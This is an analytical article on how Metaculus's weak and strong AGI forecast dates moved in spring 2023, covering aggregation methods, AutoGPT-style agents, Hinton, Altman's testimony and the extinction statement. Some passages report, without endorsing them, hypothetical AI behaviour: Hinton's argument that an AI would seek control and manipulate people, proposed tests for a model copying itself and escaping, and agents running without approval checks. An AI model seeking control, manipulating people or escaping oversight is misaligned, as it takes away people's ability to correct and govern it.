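# Metaculus forecasts of artificial general intelligence, April to June 2023

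## The two Metaculus questions and where they stood in March 2023

Metaculus is an online platform where members of the public put probabilities on future events, and the site scores them once the outcome is clear. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started it, according to Metaculus' *FAQ*, and a public benefit corporation (a company with a declared public purpose) runs it. Users had made more than two million forecasts by the time of *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023), a study of the site's exchange rate forecasts. The site resembles a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares whose price represents a probability. But Metaculus users enter the probability directly, so a newcomer can take part without staking anything.

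Metaculus's two best-known questions about AI concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people. On the weak AGI question (number 3479), forecasters estimate when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" system. On the strong AGI question (number 5121), the system has to pass harder tests, including one of robotics. People usually quote the median date, by which the combined forecast gives the event a 50% chance of having happened.

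Both median dates had moved much earlier by the end of March 2023. Over the next three months, the first widely used AI agents appeared, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google, the US Senate heard testimony on AI, and there was a public warning that AI might cause human extinction. Whether any of this moved the forecasts further depends partly on exactly what people were forecasting and how Metaculus combined their answers into one date.

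### What would count as general AI

Metaculus opened the weak AGI question on 18 January 2020, under the title *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). The full wording survives in a repost, Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). According to the background text, expert surveys disagreed wildly, and the question's author hoped a crowd could narrow the range. In one survey, half of the AI researchers gave a 50% chance of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth thought the odds would not reach 50% until 2100 or later.

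The resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide when a question is settled, require one system to do four things:

- Reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with people and machines and try to tell them apart. The standard is that of the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a chatbot that could pass for human in typed conversation. Nobody ever won it.
- Score 90% or more on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as the Winogrande dataset. These are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that only common sense resolves: if the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because "it" is too big, what is too big?
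- Match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In 2016 that meant a score of 600. The system has to work from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen image and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

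All of these tasks were supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person. Two of the conditions also limit how the system learns, which is a problem for language models. A large scrape of the web may well contain more than ten SAT exams, and a model trained on it would then fail the SAT condition whatever its score. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post of 7 May 2023, called the Turing test the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one, with a judge who can look for the machine's weak spot. Judges in earlier Loebner contests had also given the chatbots Winograd schemas, so a program good enough for the silver prize would probably have to handle those anyway.

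The strong AGI question followed on 23 August 2020 as *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). Manifold, a prediction market that runs on play money, later copied its criteria into a market of the same name. Here "at least some humans" must be able to do each task, a much higher bar than the typical graduate. The system has to:

- Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio files. The judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and to unmask the machine. One well-designed demonstration is enough.
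- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, given suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people. Again a single demonstration will do.
- Average at least 90% on MMLU, a question-and-answer test across dozens of academic and professional subjects that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built, and score no lower than 75% in any one subject.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in APPS, another benchmark from Hendrycks' circle, on the first attempt. The system may not generate many programs and submit the best.

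The first forecasters cannot have seen this text, because the question opened in August 2020 and APPS came out in 2021. Metaculus must have revised the criteria after the question opened, so the earliest forecasts on the strong question were for a somewhat different test.

Both questions also require the system to be "single" and "unified". A chatbot combined with a separate game-playing program similar to a chess engine would not qualify. The system must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, or to report its progress and name the objects it sees while it plays the game or builds the car. This requirement is meant to exclude collections of specialised parts, not to add a test of introspection.

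The clause may exclude less than it seems to. A developer could train one language model further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the Atari game. The result would be a single network with no separate game-playing component, and it could talk about all of its tasks, yet it might be no better than before at anything else. It would satisfy the wording without being general in the sense that most people care about. Conversely, a system could transform office work and scientific research but leave the strong question open because it had never assembled a model car.

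A public demonstration settles either question, as does a confident and credible statement from the developers that their system could meet the criteria. For the weak question, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing vote on disputed cases. For the strong question, a committee with the same make-up can settle the matter on its own initiative. Both questions use the date of the first public description of the system and its abilities, even if a laboratory had the system months earlier.

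### How the site turns forecasts into one date

A forecaster on a date question does not name a single year. Using sliders, they draw a probability distribution over the possible dates, from one curve or several, and can leave some probability beyond the end of the range. The site then combines these distributions into what it calls the community prediction. Metaculus describes the procedure roughly as follows:

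1. Keep only the latest forecast from each person.
2. Number the forecasts by age, from 1 for the oldest up to N for the newest.
3. Give each forecast a weight that rises with its number.
4. Combine the weighted forecasts. The median date is the point at which the combined probability reaches 50%, and the dates at 25% and 75% mark the interquartile range, the usual measure of how uncertain the forecast is.

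That description is current, but Metaculus also weighted forecasts this way in 2023. A Metaculus employee who analysed the site's data in *Wisdom of the crowd vs. the best of the best of the best* (2023) called the community prediction a recency-weighted median, and added that a forecast's weight depends on its place in the order of forecasts, not on its date. Metaculus has elsewhere used the phrase "time-weighted median", which is a little misleading, because a two-year-old forecast keeps its full weight if nobody else forecasts, and one made this morning loses most of its weight if many people forecast tomorrow.

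According to analysts who worked with Metaculus data, the weight of a question's nth forecast, counting from the oldest, is proportional to e^√n. On a question with 747 forecasters, the newest forecast has a weight of e^27.3 and the oldest a weight of e^1, a ratio of about 270 billion. The older half of the forecasts, more than 370, hold about 0.02% of the total weight. The newest 27 hold about 40%, and the newest 36 or so hold half.

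The number 27 is about the square root of 747. If N forecasters are ordered from newest to oldest, moving k places back from the newest multiplies the weight by about e^(−k/2√N). When k is √N, that factor is e^(−1/2), or 0.61, and the newest √N forecasters carry roughly 40% of the total weight. This share is the same for any large question, so with 10,000 forecasters, the newest hundred would carry about 40%.

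Suppose the 27 newcomers, who hold 40% of the weight, all think AGI will arrive very soon and place their whole distributions earlier than nearly everyone else's. They supply 40 of the 50 percentage points that the combined forecast needs to reach its median, so the other 720 people have to supply only ten of their 60. The median then moves to the date by which those 720 collectively gave about a one-in-six chance of AGI. If they gave a 50% chance by 2040 and a one-in-six chance by 2030, the published date would move ten years earlier without any of them changing their mind. This is an extreme case, since real newcomers disagree with each other and many agree with the crowd. But a median can fall because people revise their views or because different people take part, and the headline date doesn't show which.

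The same mechanism can also keep a forecast date from moving. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) pointed out that the scoring system rewarded people for copying the community median. One of its authors, a top-50 forecaster on the site, estimated that someone could reach the top 100 within months by copying. Copiers rarely update their forecasts, and while those forecasts are recent they pull the aggregate towards where it stood when they were copied. A button that lets users reaffirm an old forecast has a related effect, because it makes the forecast count as new although the user's view hasn't changed. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* recommended the button as a way to improve the aggregates.

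Some evidence shows how much individual forecasters affect the community prediction, but it comes only from yes-or-no questions. In a Metaculus Journal analysis, an employee of the site removed one forecaster at a time and recomputed the community prediction's Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast, where lower is better. More than 90% of the contributions changed the score by no more than 2%, but a single person could sometimes improve or worsen it by 5 to 10%, even on questions with over a hundred forecasters. The employee called the recency-weighted median "a bit jumpy" but found it hard to beat. Date questions that may stay open for decades could behave differently, and their error could not yet be measured because they had no outcome.

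Metaculus also computed a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to forecasters with good track records. It was barely more accurate on the questions that resolved in 2021, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108 for the community prediction, and the site retired it in November 2024. In 2023 Metaculus usually hid it while a question was open, so the AGI dates that circulated that spring were community predictions, which are sensitive to newcomers' forecasts.

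### The medians up to March 2023

Few dated records of the forecasts exist from before 2023. For the strong question in 2020 and 2021, the best evidence is the shape of a plot that readers discussed in March 2023, which shows the predicted year moving later throughout 2021. The trend then reversed, and the biggest shift in either question's early history came in the spring of 2022, when the predicted year moved much earlier. By 31 October 2022, the weak question's median was 2028.

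On 24 March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Chris Leong published *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Leong reported that the weak date was a little over two years away (2025) and the strong date about ten years away (roughly 2033). The weak median had come about three years closer in less than five months. Leong found this concerning, stressed that the dates were for when a system would be publicly announced, not when it would first exist, and wondered whether the forecast might be the "fire alarm" for AGI that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had said would never sound.

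The weak median has only two dated readings, five months apart, which are too few to show whether it fell steadily or all at once. More data is available for the strong question, because a reader commenting under Leong's post plotted the history of its community prediction with code by Rylan Schaeffer and fitted a straight line.

The line fell by 5.5 predicted years for every calendar year. The reader then extended it to the point where the predicted date and the current date would coincide, and got 9 October 2025. An earlier download of the same data had given a slope of 6.5 and a slightly earlier crossing. Another reader objected that the plot looked like an upside-down V, so fitting a single line to all of it made little sense. The first reader tried again with only the forecasts from 2022 onwards, and got a slope of 16 years per year and a crossing on 31 October 2023.

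The steeper, 16-year line fits late March 2023 better than the 5.5-year line. The actual median was then about 2033, which is also roughly what the 16-year line gives. The 5.5-year line, run backwards from its crossing point, gives a value close to 2040, six or seven years too late. It was mostly an average of the rise and the fall. The better fit does not make the 16-year line a good guide to the future. That line also implies a strong median of about 2053 at the start of 2022, and any line from there to 2033 will look steep, whether the median dropped gradually or all at once.

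Other readers gave more or less this reply. One remarked that the choice of model can determine the conclusion in advance. Another saw no continuing trend to extrapolate, only a single steep revision in early 2022 followed by a very noisy stretch that was flat or gently falling.

The readers also disagreed about when the break came. One put it in December 2021 and was puzzled, because the obvious causes were new systems from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI (Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2, Flamingo and Gato) that all appeared between late March and mid-May 2022. Another suggested chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its intermediate steps, because it had started to attract attention around the turn of the year. A third thought the data too noisy to identify a month, since some forecasts from early 2022 gave later dates than those from late 2021. A cause in spring 2022 best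 fits the timing of the large fall, but the plot alone cannot establish it.

Extending the line is also questionable in principle, because forecasters who could see that their median would be several years lower in six months ought to lower it today. A predictable trend in a forecast is a sign that somebody is reacting too slowly. One version of this complaint in the thread was that well-informed people should have expected GPT-4 three years earlier and updated then. The reply was that most people had no access to such systems before their public release and could not tell real progress from the hype that had surrounded earlier products such as IBM's Watson, so for them the news was a few months old. This is a fair defence of the forecasters. It is also an argument against the extrapolation, since a median that falls because of surprises will stop falling when they stop.

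Leong's two dates were about eight years apart. A reader also complained that they did not fit Metaculus's forecast on another question, the time from weak AGI to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Someone answered that different criteria might explain the mismatch. The first reader replied that superintelligence should not arrive before strong AGI, so the forecast for that interval should be at least as long as the gap between the two dates. Different people answer different questions on Metaculus, and the aggregation does not force their answers to agree.

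The following quarter began with the sudden popularity of AutoGPT, a program that let a language model set and pursue its own subtasks. The competing readings of the plot implied different strong medians for the end of June. If the median kept falling at 16 years per year, it would drop four years, to about 2029. At 5.5 years per year, it would drop a little under a year and a half. If the big revision was already over, it would stay close to 2033.

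## AutoGPT and the first language-model agents, from April 2023

A chatbot answers one message and then waits for the next. In late March 2023, two people working separately published programs that generated the next message automatically. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, showed his on Twitter on 28 March, and a friend who saw it came up with the name BabyAGI. Two days later Toran Bruce Richards, who runs a software company in Edinburgh, uploaded AutoGPT to the code-sharing site GitHub. People soon called such programs agents. A language-model agent calls a model in a loop to plan steps, use tools and act on the results.

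Neither Richards nor Nakajima was trying to work towards AGI. Fast Company reported that Richards wanted a program to email him the day's AI news, and found that language models were bad at tasks that needed long-term planning. *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) reports that Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder" for their start-ups and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. He later decided that his program worked better as a general assistant.

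### A language model in a loop

Neither program contained a new model. Both sent text to GPT-4 over the internet, ran up a charge with OpenAI for each request, and built the next request partly from the last answer. GPT-4 itself wrote a description of Nakajima's system from the code, *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications* (2023). The user supplies an objective and a first task, and the program then repeats four steps:

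1. Take the task at the front of the list and have GPT-4 carry it out.
2. Store the result in Pinecone, a database that finds stored text by similarity of meaning, so that later requests can include whatever seems relevant.
3. Have GPT-4 propose new tasks in the light of the result, avoiding any that are already on the list.
4. Have GPT-4 put the list in order of priority, and go back to the start.

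The simplified version on GitHub had 105 lines of code. Nakajima's original could carry out a task only by writing text about it. For example, it could draft an email to a customer but not send it. Other developers soon built versions that could act on the internet.

AutoGPT had tools from the beginning. *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) shows one step from a run whose goal was to make a to-do list website with Vue, a web framework. GPT-4 answered in a fixed format, with a thought, the reasoning behind it, a plan, a criticism and a command. It proposed checking whether Vue had a newer version, wrote "None" for the criticism, and gave the command to search Google. The program would then run the search and put the results into the next prompt. Other commands handled files, ran code, generated images or started further agents.

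The project's documentation, *Auto-GPT* (2023), called the program one of the first examples of GPT-4 "running fully autonomously", although by default it stopped after each step until the user approved the proposed command, gave feedback or authorised a fixed number of further steps. A "continuous mode" removed this check. The documentation advised against using it, because the program might run forever or do things the user would not normally allow.

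### Popular, but not yet useful

Xiao wrote that by 13 April AutoGPT had collected 44,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) in seven days, and it became the top project on the site. The code was free, and anyone with a paid OpenAI account could run it. Kahn attributed BabyAGI's popularity partly to its simpler code and partly to its whimsical name. Users posted videos of agents looking for sales leads, and others reported using them to research products or to write and debug software.

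Finished work was much harder to find. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his April essay *On AutoGPT* that the program had accomplished "absolutely nothing", then conceded that this was not quite fair. Some users found it faster than GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing for market research, but nearly all the good reports were about things those products could already do, perhaps with a little more prompting. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* found little use for BabyAGI beyond making lists, although some users had got it to write working code after much trial and error. AutoGPT's developers doubted in its documentation that it would do well in complex business settings, and asked anyone who found otherwise to share the results.

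A LessWrong thread of 24 April was titled *"GPT agents" are cool experiments, but the demos look sort of fake?* One reader replied that the word "fake" could prompt a misleading comparison with the cinema audience of 1895 said to have run from a film of an approaching train.

Agents often got stuck in loops. Xiao cited users whose AutoGPT was still looping after a whole night, and said this happened because the program had only a few commands and GPT-4 was not good enough at breaking a problem into steps those commands could perform. Mowshowitz described agents that got distracted, became confused or left work half done. Stored memory helped only partly, because GPT-4 could take in about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) per request, so an old decision affected the next step only if the database search retrieved it.

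Each step of the loop also cost money. Xiao assumed that each request filled the 8,000-token limit, with 80% of it prompt and 20% answer. At OpenAI's prices, 6,400 prompt tokens cost $0.192 and 1,600 answer tokens cost $0.096, for a total of $0.288 a step, or $14.40 for a small task of 50 steps. This estimate is probably too high, since AutoGPT's developers estimated that a full day of development could cost as much as $20, and a day's work must have included more than one short run. Xiao also complained that AutoGPT could not save a successful series of steps for later use, so somebody who had paid for a Christmas recipe would have to pay the same again for a Thanksgiving one.

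### Whether a loop and a memory were enough

Kahn told readers that BabyAGI was not AGI, despite its name. People disagreed more about how much was still missing. The software designer Andy Matuschak called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", because it did as well as a well-educated teenager on short intellectual tasks, and often much better. If he was right, an external memory would help with the amnesia, and running the model in a loop would let it build up long tasks from short ones.

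The blogger z0u took this line of thought furthest, in a post of 5 June. The blogger argued that a system like AutoGPT should be able to learn almost anything, because it writes to its memory and the memories go into later prompts. Better prompts might remove its remaining limitations. z0u gave a 1% chance that people with an undisputed AGI would one day look back at AutoGPT and see that it already had all the necessary components, and found even 1% astonishingly high.

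Mowshowitz made a more modest case for agents. AutoGPT splits a task into subtasks until each one is small enough for the model to do directly. Once it can reliably do somewhat larger subtasks, it can combine them to attempt bigger tasks. Better memory, prompts and monitoring could therefore produce large jumps in ability without a new model. Even so, Mowshowitz expected agents to stay severely limited in the short term. The economically important effects would start with a model like GPT-4.5, or in about a year if such a model took a long time to arrive.

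Errors accumulate when an agent builds on the results of earlier subtasks. If GPT-4 gets each step right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, a 50-step task succeeds about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 61% of the time. The real odds are better because a good agent catches some of its mistakes, but the same model makes the mistakes and checks for them. The description of Nakajima's system listed this dependence on GPT-4's accuracy among its main risks. Users were still complaining about it later. One commenter on Manifold's *Will AutoGPT-style AI Agents mostly work before the end of 2024?* wrote that agent frameworks simply went "nuts", and that it was far easier to spend the time coding a system directly.

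The writer Sarah Constantin, whose essay Mowshowitz discussed at length, thought that agents lacked two more basic things that a truly dangerous agent would need: a causal model of the world, and goals that stayed the same when its way of describing the world changed. She thought nobody was close to building either, and did not expect such a system in the 2020s and probably not in the 2030s. Mowshowitz answered that any working model of the world has to include causes, and that years of tinkering by people across the internet would produce goals about as stable as a person's. He also thought the financial rewards were too large for people to leave the problem alone.

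AutoGPT's failures in April fit both accounts. GPT-4 may have lacked something that no surrounding program could supply, or the surrounding programs may have failed because they were only a few weeks old.

On 3 May, NMorrison (2023) asked Metaculus forecasters about a narrow version of this dispute in *Before July 1, 2023, will an agentized-LLM system improve itself?* "Agentized LLM" was an early term for a language-model agent. AutoGPT could write and run code, and its own code was public, so a capable enough agent might be able to improve itself. The question was part of the site's Breaking News Tournament and attracted 226 forecasters and 51 comments. It closed on 30 June with the community prediction at 1%, and resolved No on 5 July.

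The community prediction had probably been well above 1% for some of that time. Metaculus gave it a baseline score of 81.3, averaged over the life of the question, on a logarithmic scale where a constant 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. A steady 1% would have scored about 98.6, and a steady 12% roughly 81.3. If the score covers the whole period, forecasters took the possibility fairly seriously in May and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. The outcome is only weak evidence about agents in general, because the question covered only two months.

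Metaculus (2023) also asked when somebody would first report that a system like AutoGPT had done significant real-world harm. Between 14 May and 10 June, 43 people made forecasts, with a median of 5 May 2024 and an interquartile range from 30 November 2023 to 13 January 2025. An agent needs less competence to do harm than to improve itself. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, thought agents might become hard to control, but told Kahn that for now the most immediate risk was a large bill from OpenAI.

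### The AGI dates after March

No known reading of either median AGI forecast is firmly dated to April 2023, though two undated readings may come from that month.

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gave the weak date as January 2026, based on 747 forecasters, and the strong date as October 2031. The article was published no earlier than late March, since it mentions Microsoft researchers' remark about a "glimpse of AGI" in GPT-4, and no later than 18 July, when the Lifeboat Foundation (2023) reposted it. It gives the weak date "about a year ago" as October 2042 and the strong date a year earlier as mid-2057. Those figures must come from before the large fall in the spring of 2022. By July 2022 the forecast dates were probably much earlier, so the article is more likely to be from late March, April or perhaps May.

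The second reading comes from Manifold's market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* Its creator noted that Metaculus's date for weak AGI was 18 October 2025 when the market opened. The opening date is missing and could well be before April, because the weak AGI median fell by about three years over the winter and may have passed October 2025 as it did.

The Decoder's figures are therefore better to compare with those Chris Leong gave on 24 March in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. Leong's weak date was a little over two years away. The Decoder's, January 2026, was about two years and nine months away in early April. So the weak date had stayed roughly flat or slipped later by perhaps half a year. There is no sign that it was still moving earlier at the winter's pace, which would have brought it to about the end of 2024 within another month.

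The strong date seems to have moved earlier instead, from roughly 2033 to October 2031. Leong's "10 years" is a round number, so the true change could be anything from a few months to about two years. The October 2031 reading also isn't enough to choose between the trend lines that LessWrong readers had fitted in March. Starting from March 2033, a median that fell by 16 years per year would reach October 2031 in late April, and one that fell by 5.5 years per year would reach it in late June. The steeper line fits a little better if the article is from the spring. It is also unclear whether agents contributed to the change, because The Decoder credited recent advances in language models generally and did not mention AutoGPT.

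### Conditions that agents did not help to meet

The forecast date for weak AGI may have stayed where it was because agents did little to help a system meet the question's conditions. Metaculus users' comments from these weeks have not been found, including the 51 comments on the self-improvement question. The closest substitute is the comment thread on Manifold's weak AGI market, but its comments are undated and some were clearly written after the spring of 2023.

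One Manifold user bet 500 units of play money on No, citing Montezuma's Revenge and the unified-system requirement. Another claimed that AI had already met every condition except the Turing test and unification. A third replied that nobody had solved Montezuma's Revenge to the standard the question required.

These two conditions were particularly hard for agents to meet. AutoGPT had commands for web searches, files and code, but none for viewing a game screen. Calling a separate Atari-playing program would have broken the unified-system condition. Agents got most of their new abilities by calling outside tools, so that condition was a bigger obstacle for them than for a model working alone.

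Running a model in a loop also could not help it meet the SAT condition's limit on training data, because the loop does not change what the model has already learned from. One commenter doubted that any developer would remove SAT questions from its training data just to satisfy Metaculus.

Another user asked whether weak AGI had already arrived, since somebody could connect ChatGPT to a robot and have it reflect on its mistakes. A commenter who worked on language processing and lived with a roboticist disagreed, arguing that the model would gain little from reflecting on a failed movement because it would not know why the movement had failed. The commenter added that a question in words has many acceptable answers, while a small error in controlling a robot can produce a wildly wrong result. This matters more for the strong AGI question, which requires assembling a model car.

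The Manifold market's creator planned to resolve it by whether most industry experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived, not by Metaculus's criteria. The creator more or less expected AI to qualify as weak AGI by the end of 2025, but bet on No, doubting that the experts would admit it.

The criteria could also be too easy. When Metaculus's range for the strong question ran from 2026 to 2047, a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, raised the possibility that a rigid model might pass every test without being able to develop new capabilities for itself. Neither AGI question requires a system to improve itself.

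## Hinton, Altman and the extinction statement, May and June 2023

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a 75-year-old computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies today's language models, announced that he had left Google and was worried about the technology he had helped to build. On 16 May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate his own industry. On 30 May both men signed a one-sentence warning about human extinction from AI. All three events concerned the dangers of AI, and Metaculus forecasters had to decide whether they were also evidence about when artificial general intelligence would arrive.

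### Hinton leaves Google

The New York Times published its interview with Hinton on 1 May. He complained the same day that the article implied he had left Google to criticise it. In a tweet reprinted in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google*, he said that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, and that Google had acted very responsibly.

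Some of his worries were about the near future. According to DW, he expected fake images and text to leave people unable to "know what is true anymore", and he feared for jobs. The Decoder reported that he also worried about autonomous weapons. He set out the longer-term danger two days after the interview, in a talk covered by MIT Sloan. He argued that more control helps an AI system achieve whatever goal it has, so it will probably start to seek control. If it is also much smarter than people and has read everything they ever wrote about manipulation, it can persuade them to do what it cannot do itself. The argument does not depend on when such a system is built.

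In the Times interview, Hinton said he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" and no longer did, but he gave no new estimate. Wired's *What Really Made Geoffrey Hinton Into an AI Doomer* (2023), which came out by 8 May, reported that he now thought it more likely to be five to 20 years. In an interview carried by Technology Times, he gave the same range but would not rule out a year or two, or even 100 years. He told Lazarus, of the Spectator, "maybe 20 years, maybe five years". Later in May, according to Musto, he told the radio network NPR that general AI was "maybe only five years away". Five years was already the lower end of his range, so the NPR remark does not show that his estimate had shrunk within weeks.

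Hinton was not very confident in his estimate of five to 20 years. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, a summary on AISafety.info, notes that Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, also gave five to 20 years in 2023. Bengio gave the range as a 95% confidence interval, while Hinton was less sure. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge complained that people discussed how afraid Hinton was and how many experts agreed with him, but ignored how confident he was.

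Hinton's range of five to 20 years, counted from May 2023, runs from 2028 to 2043, with a midpoint in late 2035. The last exact figure for the strong AGI question, October 2031, was well inside that range and closer to its early end. A forecaster who adopted Hinton's range and took its midpoint as a median would have moved the strong AGI date about four years later. Hinton was talking about AI smarter than people, which is probably a higher bar than the strong question sets, so the forecaster could reasonably subtract a few years, but would still have no reason to move the date earlier than October 2031.

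Metaculus forecasters had once agreed with Hinton's earlier estimate of 30 to 50 years. In the spring of 2022, that range meant 2052 to 2072, and the strong median was mid-2057. The forecasters gave up that view about a year before Hinton publicly did. The same AI systems may well have changed everybody's mind, since Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* also dates the start of his rethinking to 2022.

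Hinton gave Wired two reasons for the change, which Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #11* around 11 May. The first was that PaLM, Google's large language model, had explained a joke he made up a few months earlier, after he had said for years that AI would not be able to do this for a long time. The second was that he had assumed software would have to become about as complex as the brain before it became much more capable, but PaLM was far simpler than a brain and could still do reasoning that takes people a lifetime to learn.

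Neither reason was a new technical result. Google had shown PaLM explaining jokes when it announced the model in April 2022, and outside developers had been able to use it since March 2023. Hinton's example therefore gave forecasters no evidence that he had seen something secret as a senior Google researcher.

Hinton's record of predicting dates was also mixed. In 2016 he had said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2023 software could match doctors on many image-reading tasks, but hospitals were still short of radiologists. Much later, in a CBS interview reported by Fortune, he said AGI could arrive in ten years or less.

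### Altman before the Senate

The hearing on 16 May was Altman's first appearance before Congress. LifeArchitect (2023), in the AI newsletter *The Memo*, called the proceedings "a bit of a farce" but printed the useful parts. Asked which two or three reforms he would make, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain scale, measured roughly by the computing power used in training, and could revoke the licence. Before release, a model would have to pass specific safety tests, for example on whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would check the results.

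Altman took seriously the possibility of a model escaping from its developers, but the exchanges in the newsletter contain no date for AGI. He did say that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, which ruled out a start before mid-November. LifeArchitect guessed that training would start in December.

This was a business plan rather than a technical result, but it was the most concrete information about timing from the three events, and it suggested later dates. It should still have had little effect on the forecasts. OpenAI had spent about six months on safety work and testing before it released GPT-4. If the next model needed the same, plus several months of training, it could appear in the second half of 2024. That was still more than a year before January 2026, the last known median for weak AGI. Altman had also said in April that OpenAI was not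 training GPT-5, so only the six-month period was new.

There was also plenty of technical news in the same weeks. According to the same issue of the newsletter, Google released PaLM 2 on 10 May and was already training its successor, Gemini. On 11 May Anthropic announced a version of its model Claude that could take in about 75,000 words at once. Several groups showed language models controlling robots, which is relevant to the model car assembly requirement in the strong AGI question. LifeArchitect raised its gauge of progress towards AGI from 48% to 49% because of one of these, the tidying robot TidyBot.

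The issue's lead story was also about a date. On 4 May Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, published a list of things he expected AI to do by the end of 2025, including understanding that it is a neural network and how its actions affect the world. LifeArchitect presented this as "full AGI" in two years and said it matched its own forecast, which included robots. It conceded, however, that Ngo's list covered mental more than physical abilities. If either Metaculus median did move in mid-May, Altman's testimony was only one of several possible causes.

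### One sentence on extinction

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its statement on 30 May. The signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the same level as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The 22-word statement contains no date, no experimental result and no account of how extinction would happen.

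People who expected AGI in 2028 and people who expected it in 2080 could both sign the statement. A forecaster could still argue that people seldom call for urgent action on a distant problem. Hinton himself had linked urgency to timing when he told Reuters that the risk was "close enough that we ought to be working very hard right now", as Fortune (2023) reported on 8 May. But he had already given a range for when he expected AGI, and his signature added no information about it.

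The May statement's brevity probably helped to attract signatures. An open letter earlier in the year had called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development, and more than 1,100 prominent people had signed it. Hinton called a pause "utterly unrealistic" because China would not stop if the United States did. He wanted development to continue, with comparable resources going into safety. The May statement did not call for a pause, so he could sign it without contradicting himself.

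### The medians in May and June

Leaving aside Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a June essay that discusses both questions, no known source gives an exact median for either question on a stated day between 1 May and 30 June. No interquartile range survives for that period either.

The nearest exact figures before the events are the undated ones from The Decoder. They probably predate May, because the site numbers its posts and the Metaculus article has a lower number (3726) than the report on Hinton's departure (4426). The only estimate from May or June comes from AI Impacts (2015), a research project that maintains a long-running overview of AI forecasts. Its page, last updated on 8 May 2023, put the medians of prediction markets and aggregators "in the 2030s" and those of recent expert surveys in the 2050s. The first range must refer to the strong question or something like it, since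 the weak median was far from the 2030s. The next estimate is from the following winter, when *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* gave a range for all the platforms known to AI Impacts, including Metaculus.

| Date | Event or source | Weak median | Strong median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2023 | *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* | a little over 2 years away | about 10 years away |
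| Undated, probably before May 2023 | The Decoder | January 2026 (747 forecasters) | October 2031 |
| 1 May 2023 | Hinton's departure becomes public | no reading | no reading |
| 8 May 2023 | AI Impacts | not given | in the 2030s |
| 16 May 2023 | Altman's testimony | no reading | no reading |
| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | no reading | no reading |
| 30 June 2023 | End of the quarter | no reading | no reading |
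| 29 January 2024 | AI Impacts | not given | between 2031 and 2038, across platforms |

Hinton's departure is the only event with readings reasonably close before and after it, and the later reading is accurate only to the decade. The table has no readings for about eight months after the Senate hearing and the extinction statement. It would not show a one-year jump in either direction after any of the three events.

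It helps to work out what a good reading on 30 June would have had to distinguish. Suppose the strong median was still October 2031 on 1 May. The forecast could then "settle" in two ways. The calendar date could stay put, so that AGI came two months closer in two months. Or the number of years remaining could stay the same, and then the date would slip later by two months. The trend lines that readers had fitted in March, at 5.5 and 16 years per year, give much earlier dates:

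| Pattern from 1 May | Strong median on 30 June | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Same calendar date | October 2031 | 8.3 |
| Same number of years remaining | December 2031 | 8.5 |
| Falling 5.5 years per year | November 2030 | 7.4 |
| Falling 16 years per year | February 2029 | 5.6 |

The steep trend should have been easy to see even in a casual screenshot. The two kinds of settling differ by only two months, which is less than the normal fluctuation in a forecast like this. Because an event that always stays eight and a half years away never happens, the difference becomes very large over ten years.

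The 8 May reading is consistent with all of these patterns. Even the steep line, starting from Leong's ten years in late March, would have stayed in the 2030s until early June. If AI Impacts had updated its page a month or so later, the same three words would have counted against the steep line.

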